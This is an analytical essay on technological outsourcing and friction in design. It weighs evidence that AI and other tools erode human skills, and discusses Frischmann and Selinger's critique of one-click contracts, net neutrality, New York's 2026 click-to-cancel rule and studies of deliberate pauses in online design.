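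*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020) offers some evidence of that damage. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. When 13 of them were retested three years later, the heavier users had declined more. The researchers found no sign that heavy users had turned to GPS because they thought they had a poor sense of direction. But 13 people is a very small group, and getting worse at finding your way does not make you worse at judging the news.

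### Which skills are worth keeping

Some lost skills don't matter much. L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology, responded to the Guardian essay with *Evaluating the Promise of Technological Outsourcing* on his blog, The Frailest Thing. He takes from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan the idea that every new tool pushes something aside, and points out that this may be a human skill as well as an older tool. He suggests asking:

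- What kind of labour does the tool displace: physical, cognitive, emotional, ethical or the work of the will?
- What is the labour for, and what less obvious effects does doing it have?
- Is the labour essential to those ends, or could they be reached just as well without it?
- Which skills does the labour sustain, and are they valuable in themselves or useful elsewhere?

Someone who pays another person to do charitable work for them may get the work done but loses part of what would have made the act virtuous. For news ratings, the question about skills matters most, because the habit of asking who wrote something and why is useful far beyond Facebook. Sacasas's questions improve on Frischmann and Selinger's list of six effects of outsourcing because they address what a task is for before what a person loses by giving it up.

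In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, offers a simpler test, which is to take the tool away and see what its user can do. He calls the abacus a "complementary" artifact because expert users can calculate on an imagined one. He calls a calculator or GPS "competitive" because people who lose it are no better at the task than when they started. Frischmann and Selinger make the stronger claim that people end up worse.

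The philosopher John Danaher replied to Krakauer in a 2016 essay on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank. He argues that a pen and notepad fit neither of Krakauer's categories well, because he thinks much better with them than without them, yet they don't do his thinking for him. He also argues that a new tool changes which mental tasks people face and may free them for better ones. He doubts that defenders of technology can show much about AI by citing Plato's Socrates, who wrongly feared that writing would ruin memory, since writing might have turned out badly and AI still could.

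Danaher develops the argument in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), where he accepts that people probably get worse at tasks they hand over. He cites an experiment with a river-crossing puzzle. People who had on-screen hints solved it faster at first, but those without hints later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months later. However, Danaher's bank now sorts his spending automatically, and he saves more money though he no longer tries to track his spending in his head. To make a general case against such tools, critics would have to show that the loss spreads beyond the task, or that it affects an ability so valuable that life would be much worse without it. He adds that assistants could especially help people who are short of money or time, because scarcity already uses up much of their attention.

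Danaher is more impressed by Selinger's objection to apps that send affectionate messages automatically. A text confirming a safe arrival is useful even if software sends it, but a declaration of love may matter because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment. Facebook birthday greetings fall in between. Danaher also points out that people often say "I love you" back out of habit, so anyone who objects to thoughtless messages should also object to some human ones.

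Danaher deliberately leaves political uses of AI out of his paper. If he loses track of his spending, he suffers most of the harm himself, but voters who can't judge a news story also harm everyone else. Political uses therefore give Frischmann and Selinger a stronger case than the personal uses he considers, provided that people really do lose the ability to judge the news.

### Does judgment weaken like a muscle?

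The muscle metaphor implies both that people who let a machine do the work never learn the skill and that people who already have the skill lose it. Recent evidence is considerably stronger for the first claim.

Michael Gerlich, of SBS Swiss Business School, surveyed and interviewed 666 people for *AI Tools in Society* (2025). People who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) lists the weaknesses of this study: participants reported on their own thinking, the data come from a single point in time, and the article has since needed a correction. The correlation may also arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

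Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 uses of generative AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that greater confidence in AI went with less critical thinking. This finding has a similar limit, because checking a reliable tool less often may be sensible.

Experiments give better evidence of cause. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) worked with roughly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey and gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48 per cent better than the control group during practice but 17 per cent worse on an exam without AI. A version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss.

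*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a shorter experiment in which 354 people worked on fraction problems. An AI assistant helped 191 of them with the first 12 problems, but they lost it without warning for the last three. They did worse on those three than the people who had worked alone throughout, and they gave up more readily. But a short session with a chatbot can hardly destroy a skill that people learned at school. The control group may have done better because they had just practised on 12 problems, or because the others were annoyed at losing their help.

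AI can also make people worse at judging their own performance. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which participants scored higher on logical reasoning because of ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. This gives some support to Frischmann's worry that people may not notice what they are losing.

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford found only 52 studies with strong causal evidence in a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education. The number is low partly because the screening was strict. Of the 868 papers added since October 2025, 201 used randomised or similar designs, and 32 passed the screening. AI seemed more likely to help students who used it to understand material than those who used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. Brazilian undergraduates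 prepared a presentation faster with AI and then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. American college students who used ordinary chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on tests taken without them. Some gains lasted up to a week, but the studies do not establish whether they last longer.

More sweeping summaries deserve suspicion, whichever side they favour. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes 39 meta-analyses that all reported that AI helps students. Patrick O'Neill audited 14 of them and found serious flaws. In one underlying study, nursing students had three hours a week with an instructor using AI, while the comparison group had no study sessions. On the other side, *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that frequent, unguided use of algorithms erodes critical thinking, but it set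 out to collect negative effects.

Research on earlier technology gives some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. It also cites research by Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) that links the use of digital technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though cognitive decline may also lead people to stop using their devices.

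Medicine provides the most direct evidence that trained people can lose a skill. Doctors at several Polish centres began using AI to detect polyps during colonoscopies but still did some procedures without it. Researchers compared 795 unaided procedures from before the change with 648 from after it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. *When AI performs, what remains?* cautions that this was an observational study of one specialty and did not involve generative AI. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. Still, these doctors had practised the skill for years before they had any help. It is much less clear that Facebook's users ever habitually checked the news, so its ratings may have had no such habit to weaken.

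## Frictionless design and the case for effort

Effortless technology may have drawbacks besides the loss of skills. In *Algorithm and Blues*, a Scientific American post of July 2018, Frischmann argues that a delay can be useful even to someone who learns nothing from it. He imagines a world much like Experience Machine n.0, run for efficiency, productivity and happiness, where nobody sits in traffic, searches for a film or misreads a friend. He thinks most people also care about other things, and that such a world would leave little room for those things.

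Frischmann's everyday example is the checkout queue at a grocery store. Waiting is sometimes a nuisance, but it can also be a chance to talk to a friend or a stranger, and it gives shoppers time to reconsider what they are buying. He says that "efficiency mongers" also dismiss the value of being bored, being lost and failing. He concedes that road congestion may be pure waste.

The queue is a less convincing example than it first appears. Delay gives people a chance to think, but whoever designs the queue has a lot of influence over how they use that time. Supermarkets put sweets and magazines beside it because waiting shoppers buy on impulse. And the same five-minute wait that a retired shopper enjoys may ruin an hourly worker's lunch break.

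Frischmann had already written in *Here's why tech companies abuse our data*, his Guardian essay of 10 April 2018, that the pursuit of effortless transactions, such as calling out an order to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, gave rise to "surveillance capitalism", in which companies extract personal data and make money from it. This is presumably because companies need to know a lot about their customers to serve them without asking questions, and because customers who never pause have no occasion to ask any themselves.

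Frischmann later adapted much of the essay for a law article with Susan Benesch of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023). Enthusiasts call data "the new oil" because they expect it to fuel economic growth. He prefers to think of oil as a lubricant, which removes the resistance that slows people down. He also points out that trust takes work to build, so a relationship without friction may amount to blind trust in strangers.

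According to the Guardian headline, companies abuse data "because we let them", yet in July Frischmann called it "laughable" to suggest that consumers had a real say. Both can be true if people accept each service without ever choosing the overall result. He and Selinger make this argument most fully about online contracts.

### Why nobody reads the terms

Anyone who installs an app or opens an online account sees a button marked "I agree" and a link to the terms. Clicking the button forms a binding contract. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American who read the privacy policy of every website she visited would need more than 200 hours a year, or five working weeks, not counting the terms of service. If she disliked something, she could not negotiate it and could only go without the service. Frischmann and Selinger therefore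 accept that clicking without reading is rational.

Frischmann and Selinger argue that companies and courts made it rational to accept online contracts without reading them. Designers of contract pages want to take up as little of the customer's time as possible, lose few customers and end up with a contract that a court will enforce. Because the terms are on a separate page, the company can add clauses at almost no cost, and the added length discourages customers from reading them. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court protected customers who could download a program without scrolling far enough to see that it came with a licence. Companies responded by making the notice more conspicuous, so customers now know that terms exist but are no more likely to understand them.

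The law professor Randy Barnett has compared agreeing to a click-through contract to promising to do whatever is written in a sealed envelope. Frischmann and Selinger like the comparison but doubt that users are trusting anyone when they click. Some may click the button just to get rid of an annoyance and reach what they came for.

Most critics of click-to-agree contracts object to unfair terms. Frischmann and Selinger assume for the sake of argument that all the terms are fair, and they still see harm. They fear that people who repeatedly click on cue will become inclined to do so elsewhere, even where the stakes are different. The same button has moved from websites to phones to televisions with microphones. A viewer who opens a television's privacy policy, sees that it is 50 pages long and goes back is behaving as she did on a website, though the device can now hear her family. Frischmann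 and Selinger compare the result to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture.

Frischmann and Selinger admit that they first thought people had sensibly decided to rely on courts, journalists and competition to catch the worst terms. They now answer that people cannot say when they made this decision and are poor judges of what causes their own behaviour. But a person can follow a sensible policy without remembering when she adopted it, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against Frischmann and Selinger's answer.

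Frischmann and Selinger have a better answer to the objection that nobody read paper contracts either. They reply that people who take out a mortgage or an insurance policy skip the small print but do think about the price. A free online service has no price to consider, and what users give up instead is set out in the terms they haven't read. This is a good reply, although it suggests that the main problem is that users don't see what they are giving up, rather than how easy it is to click "I agree".

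Frischmann and Selinger also compare the contract page to the factories of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who timed workers' movements to make them more productive. Web designers have similarly studied how people click and where they look. But Frischmann and Selinger found very little research on how companies developed the "I agree" button itself, and relied partly on informal conversations with designers and lawyers. In the chapter's endnotes, they mark many claims "Empirical Query", meaning that the claims still need testing.

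*Electronic Contracts and the Illusion of Consent*, Frischmann's 2019 Scientific American post responding to a New York Times editorial on the same subject, shows little of this caution. It states that the process is dehumanising, which the chapter treats as an important question still to be answered. Frischmann complains that the Times worried too much about privacy and gave no answers. He promises some, and offers the principle that freedom of contract requires freedom from contract, which presumably means that people should be able to do some everyday things without entering a written agreement. The book is more definite, proposing that courts refuse to enforce automatic contracts and require evidence that consumers thought about the most important terms.

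The legal scholar Nancy Kim reviewed the chapter warmly for Jotwell in June 2019. She found the comparison with Taylor "a bit abstruse" but the argument as a whole compelling. Jotwell exists for scholars to recommend work they like, and Frischmann and Selinger thank Kim in their acknowledgments, so her praise is weak evidence that the argument is sound. She also states their claim more strongly than they do. She writes that digital contracts are "actually erasing our humanity", while they write that the design of these contracts "might incline" people to behave like simple machines.

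### Limiting the owners of the network

In 2017 Frischmann and Selinger proposed net neutrality as a remedy that requires no effort from users. Net neutrality is the principle that companies selling internet access should not favour some traffic over the rest. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, adopted rules that stopped these companies from blocking or slowing particular content, or speeding it up for payment. Frischmann and Selinger defended the rules in Wired UK in June 2017 and again that December in *Why the FCC should prevent ISPs from micromanaging our lives*.

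Opponents of net neutrality said the government was trying to micromanage the internet. Frischmann and Selinger reply that the rules only prevented access providers from micromanaging it. They think supporters also argued badly, by focusing on whether Netflix or Google would be treated fairly and forgetting that everyone online sends as well as receives. They see net neutrality as a question of who decides what people do, whom they deal with and how they live. A provider could still charge more at busy times, since that doesn't require knowing who is doing what.

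The essay helps clarify the case for friction. An access provider that slows down a rival's videos is adding friction, and Frischmann and Selinger want to forbid it. They object to companies using their knowledge of users to decide what will be easy or hard. If so, net neutrality is a small part of the answer, because it restrains Verizon and Comcast but leaves Facebook, Google and Amazon, the companies in most of their other essays, free to arrange their services as they like.

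The United States has no federal net neutrality rules. The FCC repealed the 2015 rules in 2018 and voted to restore them in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down the new order in January 2025 before it took effect. The law firm Perkins Coie concludes in its commentary *Why FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* that the ruling changed nothing for consumers and left similar state laws in California and Washington in place. In July 2025 the FCC deleted the 41 remaining provisions of the defunct rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Eliminates Already Defunct Net Neutrality Regulations* (2025).

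California's net neutrality law is now in dispute. In *California*, a September appeal from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta and Liu (2026) warned that a federal funding deal would make the state abandon the law. Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* reports that California has since said it will accept the $1.8 billion offered for broadband but does not believe it has to stop enforcing net neutrality.

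### Putting friction back

Frischmann's later work is mostly about friction-in-design, which means adding steps or delays so that users stop and think. He first called it "friction-by-design", but the legal scholar Paul Ohm persuaded him that people would take this to mean friction was the goal, as privacy is in "privacy-by-design". Frischmann and Benesch treat friction only as a means. Their model is the speed bump, which slows drivers and, according to research in several countries, reduces injuries to pedestrians. They suggest asking of any such measure what kind of friction it creates, how it affects people, how the design produces it, what it is for, when it applies and who decides.

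Companies already use friction when it suits them, so "frictionless" design is often frictionless in only one direction. On the iPhone that Frischmann and Benesch describe, one touch turned location tracking on, but turning it off took a touch, a warning and a second touch on red text. Apple has since given users finer control over individual apps.

Much of the 2023 article is about whether American law would allow the government to require friction. The First Amendment makes it difficult to regulate what people say online. Courts are more tolerant of rules about when, where and how people speak, such as a ban on megaphones at night, provided the rules apply regardless of what is said. Frischmann and Benesch argue that a compulsory delay before posting could be allowed on the same basis. To qualify, however, the delay would have to apply to true and false messages alike.

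In *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design* (2025), Frischmann and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, propose abolishing one-click agreements. They would replace informed consent with "demonstrably informed consent", which would require a company to have reliable evidence that the customer understood the important terms. For instance, a website might explain that it sells location data, then ask the customer a question about this before letting them continue. In a January 2026 review for Jotwell, Kim describes the proposal as replacing the customer's duty to read with the company's duty to teach. She expects it to burden companies that add terms simply because they can.

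The proposal does more to inform customers than to give them bargaining power. A customer who passes the test has learned what the company will do with her data, but she still has to accept the contract as written or refuse it. Understanding the terms may help her choose between two banks, but it will help less if her child's school requires a particular app.

### New York's click-to-cancel rule

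This argument explains why Frischmann, Selinger, Vardi and Sarah Rajtmajer wrote to New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) on 15 April 2026. The department wanted to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start. Most public commenters were delighted, and one described waiting on hold for more than an hour to cancel a phone line. The four academics agreed that joining and leaving should be equally easy or difficult, but told DCWP that joining should also become harder. They feared that the rule would give a false sense of sufficient protection and make one-click consent seem normal. They cited *Re-Engineering Humanity* on the harm such contracts do, and presumably attached the excerpt for the same reason.

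The rule took effect on 1 October 2026. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption* (2026), a business must let customers cancel as easily as they signed up and through the same medium. It must also display the main terms clearly before asking for consent, a measure the four academics had said was not enough. Fines rise from $525 to $3,500 for repeated violations. The notice records support from "other academics from several educational institutions" but does not discuss making sign-ups harder.

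One provision is closer to what Frischmann wants. Businesses must remind customers before many long subscriptions renew, generally 15 to 45 days before the cancellation deadline. The reminder gives people a reason to reconsider while they can still cancel.

One-click consent was normal long before New York wrote its rule, so the academics' fear of normalising it is hard to share. Their other demand may well be right, but the city had a much easier case for removing friction than for adding it. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, estimated that the rule would save New Yorkers at least 600,000 hours and up to $162.5 million a year. Nobody has produced a comparable figure for the benefits of slower sign-ups.

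### Do pauses work?

Some interruptions can protect people. Frischmann and Benesch cite a 2008 laboratory study by Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong, who sent simulated phishing messages to 60 people to test whether browser warnings would protect them. When the warning interrupted what people were doing, 79 per cent of those who saw it heeded it. Only one participant heeded a passive warning that was easy to ignore. The interruption gave people important new information when they needed it, which most contract notices don't do.

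Effects on social media are smaller. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico reported a randomised experiment on Twitter in which some users who were about to post something offensive saw a prompt asking them to reconsider. They posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than users who saw no prompt. That is a lot of tweets across a large platform, but most of the offensive ones were still posted. Twitter also began asking people whether they wanted to open an article before sharing it, and said that they then read more.

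WhatsApp reported a much larger change. After false rumours of child kidnapping led to lynchings in India in 2017 and 2018, the company restricted forwarding. It later limited messages that had already been forwarded five or more times to one chat at a time, and said that their spread fell by 70 per cent. This is the company's own figure, with no control group, and it does not show that anyone stopped to think. Forwarding a message to 20 chats one by one is tedious, so the limit would reduce forwarding even by people who never considered whether the rumour was true. It would also slow accurate messages, such as flood warnings, just as much.

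Prompts can also backfire. TikTok puts a warning in front of some videos, and Frischmann and Benesch suspect that the warning makes some users more eager to watch. They say that without published research, legislators and the companies that try such measures are "groping in the dark".

Evidence from contracts and finance is thin. Vivien Caetano, writing for the behavioural design organisation ideas42, says that a credit union that added friction and reminders received fewer service calls and more on-time repayments. The reminders may explain most of the improvement. *The case against efficiency* (2026) argues for friction on social media and proposes several experiments to study it, which suggests that much research remains to be done.

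Frischmann explains in *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, an interview with speculativefriction, that he has begun to apply his ideas to AI systems. The best support for designing effort into a product may come from the Turkish students who practised mathematics with a chatbot that gave only hints. They were practising something they would later have to do alone, but someone opening a bank account is not training for anything, so a test of her understanding needs a different justification.

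### Wasted time, unequal burdens and cookie banners

Frischmann and Benesch do not deny that friction takes time. They reply that critics should measure the lost time instead of assuming that it outweighs the benefit, and that people could make the same complaint about speed bumps. They don't want friction everywhere, and say that too much would probably bring the digital economy to a halt. This is reasonable, but supporters of friction should measure the lost time too. By a rough calculation, a person who signed up for 100 services a year and spent two minutes learning the main terms of each would lose only a little over three hours, compared with the 200 hours that reading every privacy policy would take.

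A more serious difficulty is that the same obstacle is harder for some people than for others. Frischmann and Benesch quote the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who points out that speed bumps are worst for cyclists, ambulances and people whose cars have poor suspension. Online, the puzzles that ask users to prove they are human can shut out people with visual or cognitive disabilities. A comprehension test could do the same to people with limited English, and would be hardest on those who are already short of time. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge such problems and say that the distribution of burdens should be considered, but they do not say how to solve them. A company could offer the explanation in several languages or read it aloud. It would also need to give people who fail the test some way to continue, or the law would exclude the customers it was meant to protect.

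Cookie banners raise the hardest objection, because they were supposed to make people stop and choose. Many users now dismiss them as automatically as they click "I agree". Frischmann and Benesch concede that the banners may meet with more fatigue and frustration than tolerance. They suspect that people tolerate an obstacle more readily when they understand the reason for it, and suggest that some designs may have to teach that reason. They could add that many companies make accepting cookies easier than refusing them, so the banners are a poor example of friction designed for the user's benefit.

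Even a well-designed pause would lose its effect if people met it ten times a day. Frischmann and Selinger themselves say that repetition turns a decision into a reflex, and a quiz can become as routine as clicking a button. Their remedy therefore depends on there being far fewer contracts. The book mentions "lollipop contracts", written agreements about matters too trivial for anyone to have bothered with a paper contract. If the owners of a recipe site had to teach every visitor its terms, they might decide to drop them.
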